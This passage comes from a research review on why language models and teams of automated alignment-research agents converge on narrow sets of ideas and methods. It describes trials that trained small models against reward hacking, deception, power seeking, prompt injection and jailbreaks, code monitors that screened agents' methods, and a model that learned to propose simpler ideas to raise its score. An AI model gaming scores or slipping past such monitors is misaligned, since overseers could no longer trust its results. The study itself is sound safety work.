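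One example concerns language models made up of many parts called experts. A device with little memory can hold only a few experts at once, and it loses time fetching the others. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses the experts so that it would reuse recent ones more often. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the language model unchanged and predicting from the user's prompt which experts it would need, so that the device could fetch them early. Another agent, also running on Qwen3.8-27B, proposed much the same retraining as the paper. The prediction method doesn't count as a match for the paper's approach, but it could still be a good idea.

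### Does different mean too narrow?

Idea matching measures how far machine ideas differ from human ones, not how narrow they are. In machine learning systems, agents running on a model called K2 Horizon, which were assigned topics and could see their peers' work, had an idea diversity of 84.6%, almost equal to the human 85.0%. Yet their idea matching was only 1.3%, compared with 13.6% for people. The diversity comparison favors the agents, because there were far more human papers and so more chances for them to overlap. Even so, the agents' proposals were not especially repetitive, though they missed nearly everything that people worked on.

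The human level of matching partly reflects how much human researchers converge. Papers from the same year can match because their authors are following the same trend or have read the same recent work. The agents had no access to anything published in 2026. If no two human papers had ever matched, low matching by the agents would have revealed little about the agents' ideas.

The agents were not simply repeating old work either. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals shared 4% to 6% of their weighted content with earlier papers, compared with 10% for the human papers from 2026. So the unmatched proposals might have been good opportunities that people had overlooked.

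Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 experienced reviewers, who read the titles, abstracts and summaries of 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals matched a human paper at least on the problem, and the other half matched none. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
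|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a human paper | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals that matched none | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| All human papers | 54.0 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |

The reviewers judged the unmatched proposals the least likely to succeed, which counts against the idea that they were overlooked opportunities. The comparison with human papers is not entirely fair, because the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as machine-written, which may have affected their scores. But neither problem should affect the comparison between matched and unmatched proposals, because nobody had carried out either kind and reviewers recognised both as machine-written equally often.

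That comparison gives a gap of 7.6 points in expected success, with only 48 proposals in each group. The scores for contribution were almost the same, so reviewers mainly doubted that the unmatched ideas would work. They could be wrong. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored, the machine ideas lost much of their apparent advantage. An average can also hide a few good ideas, which may be all that a broad search needs. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and mistook it for a human paper.

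Models that matched more human ideas did not consistently get higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. These ratings are rough, with only 16 proposals from each model, but they are a reason not to treat agreement with people as a goal in itself. Models cannot yet replace the reviewers, at least for safety research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices between safety proposals 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

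### Would stronger models do better?

Neither Chen, Zhao and Cohan nor Zhong and colleagues tested the strongest models available, and several of the models they tested were small, cheap versions. Their results show no clear trend with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most even spread of motivations among the nine models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared. But the larger of the two open-weight OpenAI models had a less even spread than the smaller one, and the same was true of the two DeepSeek models. In *IdeaTaste*, the four models released in 2026 reached 14% of the human level on idea matching, while the two from 2025 reached 26%.

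*Reconstruction* (2026) reports a test of seven stronger models. Each had to work out the main ideas of 643 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, using only each paper's bibliography. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the AARs in the August 2026 trial, did best, recovering the idea 13.3% of the time. A bibliography reveals a lot about what the researchers were thinking, so this was easier than predicting a field's next papers.

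The rate rose to 36.0% when several models made proposals, reviewed one another's ideas and chose a winner through a tournament. It was still 31.1% for 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The test did not compare this group with one model given the same number of attempts, so the gain may come from having more candidates, from using different models or from the selection. Models can come up with many human ideas that they do not propose at the first attempt.

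## Do automated alignment researchers converge on the same methods?

Unlike models that only propose ideas, automated alignment researchers (AARs) run experiments and learn which ideas work. The results could lead them to abandon a poor first choice, or lead all of them to converge on an early success. Two trials that Anthropic published in 2026 recorded which methods such agents chose over days of work. In both, agents that picked their own directions concentrated on a few methods, though the number depends a good deal on how one groups the methods.

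### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April trial, Wen and colleagues gave teams of nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small model, called the teacher, stands in for human supervisors. It labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. If the student only learns to copy the teacher, it will copy the mistakes too. But the student may already have learned a lot about the task in its earlier training. A good method uses the flawed labels to draw out what the student learned earlier, so that it outperforms the teacher.

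The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the first two terms are the models' accuracies on a test and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0.

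The agents had to train a student to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The student had about four billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the teacher had about half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The more successful team of agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

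Several kinds of method worked. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, and scored 0.75. A third estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and scored 0.78.

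Each agent had its own workspace and could submit results for scoring any number of times. The agents followed no fixed workflow. They posted their findings to a shared forum and their code to a common store, so any agent could see what was working for the others.

### With and without separate directions

Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team a different direction and gave the agents in another team none. The directions were deliberately vague. In Anthropic's two examples, one agent was told to use some interpretability tools and another to think about reweighting the data. Clark quotes a third direction in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter on AI research, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without using labels). Beyond these directions, the agents came up with their own ideas.

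Claude then sorted every idea into one of the eleven method families. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, and the entropy of their ideas collapsed, while the agents with directions stayed spread out. The agents with directions also scored higher, though that alone does not prove that the variety was responsible.

Part of this difference follows from the design, since agents that start in nine different places will differ at first. It is more informative that they did not all drift to the same family, even though they could read one another's results and change course. This may not hold in general. In the August trial, teams whose agents started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 proposals.

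There was also only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the agents within a team, which accounts for differences between the nine agents but not for differences between teams. Because the agents shared a forum, one early success could have determined the whole team's direction.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that people supplied some of the variety. The trial therefore shows that agents can keep to different directions they are assigned, but not that they can come up with different directions themselves.

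A test that Wen and colleagues ran while developing the April trial bears on this more directly. They had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. The pool was heavily skewed towards certain directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. No agent had yet seen a score, so copying a successful agent cannot explain the skew. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this result at full scale, but it fits the earlier studies in which models repeated themselves without contact with one another.

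### Five agents on each of ten failures

The August trial covered many more problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the current version of the trial's report, describes ten alignment failures, each assigned to a separate team of five AARs. Each team had to fix its failure in a small model (two to seven billion parameters) by repeating the cycle described earlier: shared survey, proposal, half-hour training run, score and leaderboard.

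Each entry in the survey explained one published method and how to reproduce it. The AARs could add entries later. A briefing also gave them a one-line hint on how to improve each benchmark score. Every proposal was a short paper with at least five references. An AAR began each round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried.

Before training, a monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained on text from the AAR or any larger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. After training, the scoring program disqualified the method if the trained model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

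For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares.

A team stopped after 48 hours or when its scores levelled off. The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods in all.

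### One training method for most failures

Chen and colleagues sorted the methods in two ways. The simpler scheme has five categories, based on how the method trains the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In self-distillation, it learns to match the outputs it gives under more favourable conditions, such as when no user is pressuring it. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from a score. The fifth category, model merging, combines several models into one.

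| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Main training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | Preference optimisation 100% |
| Sycophancy | Caves to a user's stated belief | 216 | Self-distillation 98% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning 96% |
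| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage | 125 | Preference optimisation 95% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning 94% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning 90% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning 88% |
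| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 169 | Preference optimisation 61%, supervised fine-tuning 34% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning 59%, preference optimisation 38% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning 51%, preference optimisation 45% |

Chen and colleagues write that each alignment failure is "a method monoculture". That description is fair for the first seven rows, where one training method accounts for at least 88% of the proposals, but less so for the last three.

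Convergence was clearest for sycophancy, where almost every proposal trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. With 98% of proposals in one category, the spread was equivalent to about 1.1 equally used training methods. According to Anthropic, the agents obtained cleaner examples by activation steering, or adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes. They steered the model away from sycophantic patterns, collected its answers, and trained it to answer that way without the steering.

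The agents did know other methods, since the same Claude model chose different ones for different failures. Over all ten failures, 56% of proposals used supervised fine-tuning, 28% preference optimisation and 14% self-distillation, which is as varied as using 2.8 methods equally often. But once a team had a method for its failure, it mostly kept to it. According to Chen and colleagues, teams chose whichever method dominates the literature on their failure.

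### Did the agents test the alternatives first?

In most of these runs, the favourite method dominated from beginning to end. All but about four of the sycophancy team's 216 proposals relied mainly on self-distillation, and all but about six of the power-seeking team's 125 used preference optimisation. The reward hacking team tried only one training method. The agents had read about other researchers' results in the survey, so their choices were informed, but they hardly checked whether those results held for the model they were working on.

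Two teams, those working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it had started to perform better. This is good evidence that convergence need not be permanent when agents can see their scores. Still, both teams spent about the first half of their proposals mainly on the weaker method. The other teams might also have benefited from switching, but their leaderboards had so few alternatives that they had little chance of finding out.

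For sycophancy, there is some evidence that the agents' near-unanimous choice of method was justified. Chen and colleagues ran new teams on the same failure but restricted how they could train the model. A team limited to supervised fine-tuning, but free to build its own training data, closed at most 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. A team that could also use self-distillation closed 18.7%, and the original, unrestricted team closed 26.4%. The agents' choice therefore beat an obvious alternative, although each figure comes from a single run. Neither restricted team could use preference optimisation, the method that won out on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, and it is unknown whether that method would have done better on sycophancy.

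### A finer sorting gives a milder result

The five training methods are broad categories, so two teams can both use supervised fine-tuning and still disagree about why a model misbehaves and what it should learn instead. Chen and colleagues therefore also sorted the proposals for each failure into seven to ten method families specific to that failure.

By this measure, average evenness stayed near 0.5 throughout the runs, drifting down only slightly. That is equivalent to using 2.6 to 3.2 families equally, depending on how many families the failure had. It is well below the 0.92 that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found for methods in published human research, but the papers they studied dealt with thousands of different problems. Five people working on one problem for two days would probably also score below 0.92.

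Teams varied widely around this average. Most settled on a single mechanism partway through, but the teams working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. In the table above, those three teams used one training method for 96%, 88% and 100% of their proposals. The reward hacking team was therefore among the most varied when its proposals are classified by mechanism, even though they all used the same training method.

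Both descriptions matter for safety. If preference optimisation has a general weakness, such as teaching models to behave well only in situations that resemble their training, all of the reward hacking team's methods might share it. But if researchers have misunderstood what causes reward hacking, a team that tries many mechanisms is better protected against that mistake, even if it trains the model the same way each time.

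The proposals also shared many components. About half (51%) combined the same three sources of training data: text from templates, a public dataset and the small model's own outputs. And 63% added a component to keep the model close to its original state, which is understandable since a drop in general ability means disqualification.

Claude's judgement affects all of these figures. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent drew up the families from the literature on each failure, and Claude also sorted the ideas in April. If the model that sorts the methods reasons much like the models that proposed them, it may separate methods over differences that an outside expert would consider trivial, or miss differences that the expert would consider important.

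### Seven more teams on jailbreaks

The main August results come from one team per failure, so a chance early success could have shaped any of them. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven more teams with no human guidance and sorted their proposals into eight families. By the second half of the run, the average entropy of proposals across families had fallen to about 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. They calculated entropy over windows of eleven proposals, and a window with ten proposals in one family and one in another has roughly this entropy. Teams that started from human ideas reached the same level.

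This is the best evidence in either trial that convergence within a team is not an accident of one run. But Chen and colleagues measured each team separately, so the average would be the same whether all seven teams had settled on one family or each had settled on a different one. The difference matters to a laboratory that plans to run many teams, because it could get variety by keeping them apart if they settle on different families, but more teams would mostly mean more repetition if they all settle on the same one.

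### How much of the narrowness came from the set-up?

Some methods were impractical or banned in these experiments. Only two of the 1,601 proposals used reinforcement learning as their main method, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one processor and about 30 minutes. In April, Wen and colleagues found that directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small, and they suggest that these directions might work on more capable models. In August, the ban on training data from larger models excluded another group of methods, which a human team under the same rules would also have had to avoid.

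In August, the shared leaderboard and the shared survey, with its ready-made recipes, also encouraged imitation. One way to measure the leaderboard's effect would be to remove it and see whether the agents' methods became more varied. Chen and colleagues ran a sycophancy team whose agents could not see one another's results, but they compared its score with the original team's, not the variety of its methods. The skewed pool of ideas from April suggests that some convergence would remain without the leaderboard.

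People had also chosen the problems. All ten failures in the August trial already had public benchmarks, which generally means that other researchers had worked on them and left methods for the agents to follow. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. Both trials therefore used crisp tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which experts may disagree. Agents on a fuzzy task would have no leaderboard to draw them towards the same methods, but they would also lack a score showing that their preferred method was failing, which the two teams that switched had. Neither trial tested which effect is stronger, or whether agents would choose a varied set of problems themselves.

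### Would a human team have converged too?

Neither trial measured how widely a human team explored under the same conditions. In April, the two researchers tuned four known methods to provide a baseline and were not trying to explore widely. In August, the 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test their ideas or build on one another's results. They submitted at most seven ideas for any one failure, too few to compare with the 150 or more methods most of the AAR teams proposed.

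Their ideas offer one hint. For deception, Chen and colleagues published the best human idea alongside the best AAR method, and both have the same central mechanism, which is to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. Both also cite the same two earlier papers on making models resist pressure from users. However, the human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure, while the AAR paired true statements with false ones in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user said.

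So at least one experienced researcher, starting from much the same literature, reached the same idea as the agents. That is some reason to doubt that the agents' narrowness is unique to machines. But comparing two winning ideas reveals little about the ideas that did not win, because the best ideas tend to look alike whenever a problem has one good solution. The other human ideas might have been far more varied than the agents' other 161 proposals, or just as similar to one another.

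## Why do models and teams of agents converge?

Copies of a model repeat one another's ideas even when they have no contact, so imitation cannot be the only reason that agents converge. Models converge partly because they train on much the same literature and because developers then tune them towards answers that people like or, in some experiments, towards ideas that score well. Agents in a team also read one another's messages and results, which can narrow their ideas further.

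### A literature with favourite methods

A language model first trains by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The probability it gives to an answer therefore depends partly on how often that answer appears in the text. For example, in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the US states with a probability for each. The probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. When they simply asked for one state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

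The same is probably true of research methods. Suppose that 60% of the papers on a problem use one method, 20% use another, and two more methods account for 10% each. Two agents that choose independently, in proportion to the literature, will pick the same method with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 42%. If each agent instead proposes the method it considers most likely to work, and judges that by how many papers use it, they will agree every time. A team of agents can therefore propose a much narrower range of methods than appears in the literature it learned from.

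This fits the August AAR trial, in which most teams used the method that dominates the literature on their problem. Those agents had also read a survey of that literature, so the trial does not show how much their choices were due to training and how much to the survey.

The literature may lead people to the same ideas as models. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, found several cases in which a model, without searching for papers, proposed an idea very similar to one that people had published in the previous three months. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same problem, and a recent paper had done much the same. If the models had not seen those papers in training, they and the human researchers had reached similar ideas from the same earlier work.

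### Raters who prefer the familiar

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang and colleagues argue that these people favour typical text because familiar, easily read text seems truer and better to them. Simple algebra shows that even a mild preference of this kind can remove much of the variety in a model's answers.

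Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer *y*. Suppose that raters reward an answer for its quality and add a bonus for typicality, measured by the logarithm of that probability:

reward(*y*) = quality(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*),

where α is the strength of the bonus. Training looks for new probabilities, *q*(*y*), that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the original ones. It does this by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*. The best possible *q* has a known form, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

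*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(reward(*y*) / β).

Since exp((α/β) log *p*) equals *p* raised to the power α/β, putting the reward into this formula gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(quality(*y*) / β).

The last factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so the tuned model's probabilities for them are the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. That power is above 1 whenever raters give any bonus for typicality, and it grows as the penalty β gets weaker.

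Suppose the original model proposes four equally good methods with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is twice β, the power is three. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. They add up to 0.1, so dividing each cube by 0.1 gives the new probabilities. The table also shows how likely it is that at least one of nine independent agents proposes each method.

| | Original probability | Tuned probability | At least one of nine agents, original | At least one of nine agents, tuned |
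|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.4 | 0.64 | 99% | over 99% |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.27 | 96% | 94% |
| Method C | 0.2 | 0.08 | 87% | 53% |
| Method D | 0.1 | 0.01 | 61% | 9% |

Method D is as good as the others, but a team running on the tuned model probably would not try it, while a team running on the original model probably would. If one method were clearly better, its quality could outweigh the bonus for typicality. But research ideas often look about equally promising until somebody tests them, so typicality may well decide which ones a model proposes.

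To test whether raters give such a bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The more typical answer tended to get the higher score for helpfulness, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality. These estimates cannot be used directly in the formula, because they are based on a model's average log probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The pairs were also matched only on correctness, so raters may have preferred the more typical answers for being clearer rather than for being typical.

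In four other preference datasets, raters also chose the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 was the rater for one of the four, so replacing human raters with models might not remove the bias.

### How much variety does each stage of training remove?

Fine-tuning on example answers may reduce variety more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues had versions of one model, Tulu 3, write poems. The variety score fell from 45.4% before any tuning to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, but the drop in percentage points was larger after fine-tuning.

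*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of training Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. It measures the variety of the model's answers on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The table gives the change at each training stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
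|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers, which came from just two other models. The chat version started from that narrowed model but trained on examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore think the training data matter more than the training method. Bias among raters can still contribute, particularly in the chat version, but it cannot explain a loss that happened before preference training began.

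Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which were not worth keeping. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on a set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that mode collapse, a model's loss of variety in training, can be beneficial or harmful. Reliably giving one good answer is useful in a chatbot but a drawback in a model that has to suggest a hundred different experiments.

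The format of a request also affects how varied a model's answers are. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers that structure a chat make answers more alike, even when the model's settings allow for a lot of randomness.

### Training on experimental success

Developers could also train a model on the results of its own experiments, so that it learns to propose ideas that work. This avoids the raters' bias but has problems of its own. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula, with a measured reward *R* in place of the raters' judgement. For any two ideas *a* and *b*, it gives

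*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*) = [*p*(*a*) / *p*(*b*)] × exp((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)) / β).

If both ideas work equally well, the last factor is 1 and the ratio does not change. A model that began four times as likely to propose *a* as *b* will stay that way, so training on success does not correct a preference that came from the literature. A slight difference in reward, however, can change the ratio enormously. With β at 0.001, an idea that scores 0.60 gains a factor of about 485 million over one that scores 0.58. In a short experiment, that 0.02 difference in score could easily be luck.

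Si, Yang and colleagues tried this kind of training on two real research problems. One was to improve the algorithm that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the other was to train a small language model faster. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score, and they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for the mathematics problem or 128 for the speed problem, and an idea whose code failed scored zero.

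The average result improved; on the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds. But the best result in each round, which is what matters in a search for discoveries, fluctuated with no clear upward trend. On the speed problem, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes: swapping one standard component for another and averaging saved versions of the model. These made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

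The scoring rule helps to explain this. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail when the system tried to run them, probably because they were more complicated. The model could therefore raise its average score by reasoning less and proposing simpler ideas. Some of the gain in average accuracy may come from fewer failed runs. Si, Yang and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but saw no clear benefit and stopped early.

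The collapse is easy to miss because scores for single ideas do not measure variety across ideas. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models that become better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it when given many attempts.

Olmo 3, by contrast, kept 93% of its variety under reinforcement learning alone. A likely reason is that it trained on about 105,000 different requests, while Qwen3-30B trained on a single request for each research problem. A model that answers one request thousands of times can raise its score by settling on one kind of answer, but that wouldn't work across 105,000 different requests.

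### Searching without retraining the model

Si, Yang and colleagues also tested evolutionary search, which does not change the model. In each round, the model read some earlier ideas and their scores, then wrote a new batch. At first, half of the batch combined or varied ideas that had beaten the baseline, and half had to be completely different from earlier ideas. The share that had to be different shrank in later rounds.

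Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem reached 68.8%. On the other problem, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search also did better than generating the same number of ideas without looking at earlier results.

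The search used stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), so this is not a clean comparison with reinforcement learning. The search's best result, 69.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which discovered early on that a simpler training algorithm worked better and spent its remaining rounds building on it. About 41% of Sonnet's ideas only adjusted existing settings, compared with 4% for Opus and 5% for GPT-5, whose best results were 61.6% and 60.0%. On this problem, the search succeeded by converging early on a good finding and tuning it carefully, rather than by staying broad.

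However, Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus kept finding better solutions as the search went on. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that such a search can cover more versions of a learning algorithm than people could try by hand. The search can still converge, because thousands of versions can share one central idea.

The AARs in Anthropic's trials worked more like this search than like reinforcement learning, because nobody retrained the underlying model on their scores. The collapse that Si, Yang and colleagues saw becomes more relevant if laboratories start to train models on research results, which would be a natural way to make better AARs.

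### When agents talk to one another

Communication between agents can narrow a team's ideas without any further training. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. Most came from groups of three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, that discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. For each set-up, 50 groups worked on each topic. The table gives the Vendi score (the effective number of distinct ideas) for all topics together, and DeepSeek-V3's own ratings of the proposals out of 10.

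| Roles in the group | Effective diversity | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers, all equal | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The result for experts is surprising because people usually bring different fields together to get more varied ideas. On neuroscience, the expert groups kept combining the same three themes: modelling at several scales, changes in the connections between neurons, and clinical use. The junior groups' ideas covered memory, attention, the timing of signals, and how brains might learn without the algorithm that trains neural networks.

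Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to authority. Collaborators opened by agreeing with an earlier speaker in about 61% of discussions with a leader, and by disagreeing in fewer than 1%. Their messages also stayed closer to the leader's opening message than junior researchers' messages did to the first speaker's. But the junior researchers wrote about 1,200 words per discussion, compared with 340 for the collaborators, which gave them more room to move away from the first message. The groups with a leader also had the second-highest diversity in the table, which is hard to reconcile with authority being the main cause.

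Seniority alone does not explain the result either. When all the agents discussed as equals, senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones, averaging 3.02 within a topic compared with 2.89. The gap between junior and expert groups is also smaller within a topic, where junior groups scored 2.76 and expert groups 2.20. These within-topic scores are more relevant to a team of AARs working on one problem.

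Adding agents to a discussion did little to widen it. In a study by Chen, Tong and colleagues, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, rose from 3.09 for groups of three to 3.32 for groups of seven, an increase of about 7% with more than twice as many agents. They also divided the score by the number of agents, and this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The ratio fell because the score was divided by more agents, not because the larger groups were less diverse. If the score had stayed at 3.09, the ratio would have fallen slightly further, to 0.44.

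It is also unclear whether less communication would have helped. In one test with senior researchers, groups whose agents first wrote down ideas independently produced less varied proposals than groups whose agents saw all the messages from the start (2.67 compared with 3.13). With junior researchers, starting independently made almost no difference.

### Is the model or the interaction to blame?

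Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses mainly because of how agents interact, not because of a weakness in the model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model itself. When they stopped the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered, its answers became less accurate but no more varied, which suggests the narrowing comes from training. The two teams disagree partly because Karouzos and colleagues compared stages of training and had no groups of agents, while Chen, Tong and colleagues mostly kept to one model and changed the groups.

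The design of the group experiments suggests that the model contributes more to convergence than Chen, Tong and colleagues allow. The 50 groups on a topic never saw one another's discussions, so any similarity between their proposals must have come from something they shared, such as the model, the instructions or the topic. Discussion might make each group settle more firmly on the ideas the model produces most often, but it cannot by itself make 50 separate groups settle on the same ones. The April AAR trial supports this, since Claude's pool of ideas was skewed before any agents began working together.

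Mixing models is a more direct test. In a small test on five topics, combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in each group raised expert groups' score within a topic by 34%. Junior groups did not benefit, which Chen, Tong and colleagues take as evidence that group structure matters most. But in their larger test on all 20 topics, mixing models raised junior groups' score by about 23%, from 2.76 to 3.40. A shared model therefore seems to limit both kinds of group.

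By their scores, expert groups running on GPT-5.1 were about 24% less varied than expert groups running on DeepSeek-V3 (1.66 versus 2.20). They report the gap as 46%, but that figure uses a DeepSeek score of 3.09, which they give elsewhere for groups without distinct roles. Among junior groups, the two models did not differ significantly. How the agents interact also matters, because changing only the format of the discussion raised the score of GPT-5.1's expert groups from 1.66 to 2.82.

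### Which causes would fade as models improve?

Agents' preference for easy ideas should weaken as they become better programmers. Qwen3-30B learned to avoid complicated ideas because they often failed to run, but stronger agents can already implement most of what they propose. On the speed problem, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got more than 90% of their own ideas to run.

The formulas for *q* describe what training aims at, so better programming would not change them, and a developer that trains more successfully gets closer to the narrow result. Larger sets of human judgements would not help if the raters share a taste for the familiar. Developers can change the aim instead. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gives, so that all good answers become about equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality. Much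 of the original variety also seems to survive in the tuned model, since Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of it in Tulu 3's poems just by rewording the request.

Fine-tuning on examples doesn't have to narrow a model either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same survey question coincide. Answers from three of the four small models they tested typically coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four models came close to the human rate. They also proved that the gap between a model's rate and the human rate is at most the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's, so the gap must shrink to zero as the model learns to match people exactly.

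But a model that exactly matches its examples is only as varied as they are. In the earlier example of a literature with a 60% favourite, two agents that reproduced it perfectly would still choose the same method 42% of the time. This cause of convergence could grow stronger as AARs write more of the papers that later models learn from, because the methods AARs favour will take up a larger share of the literature. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarest cases first.

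## Has human science also crowded into a few directions?

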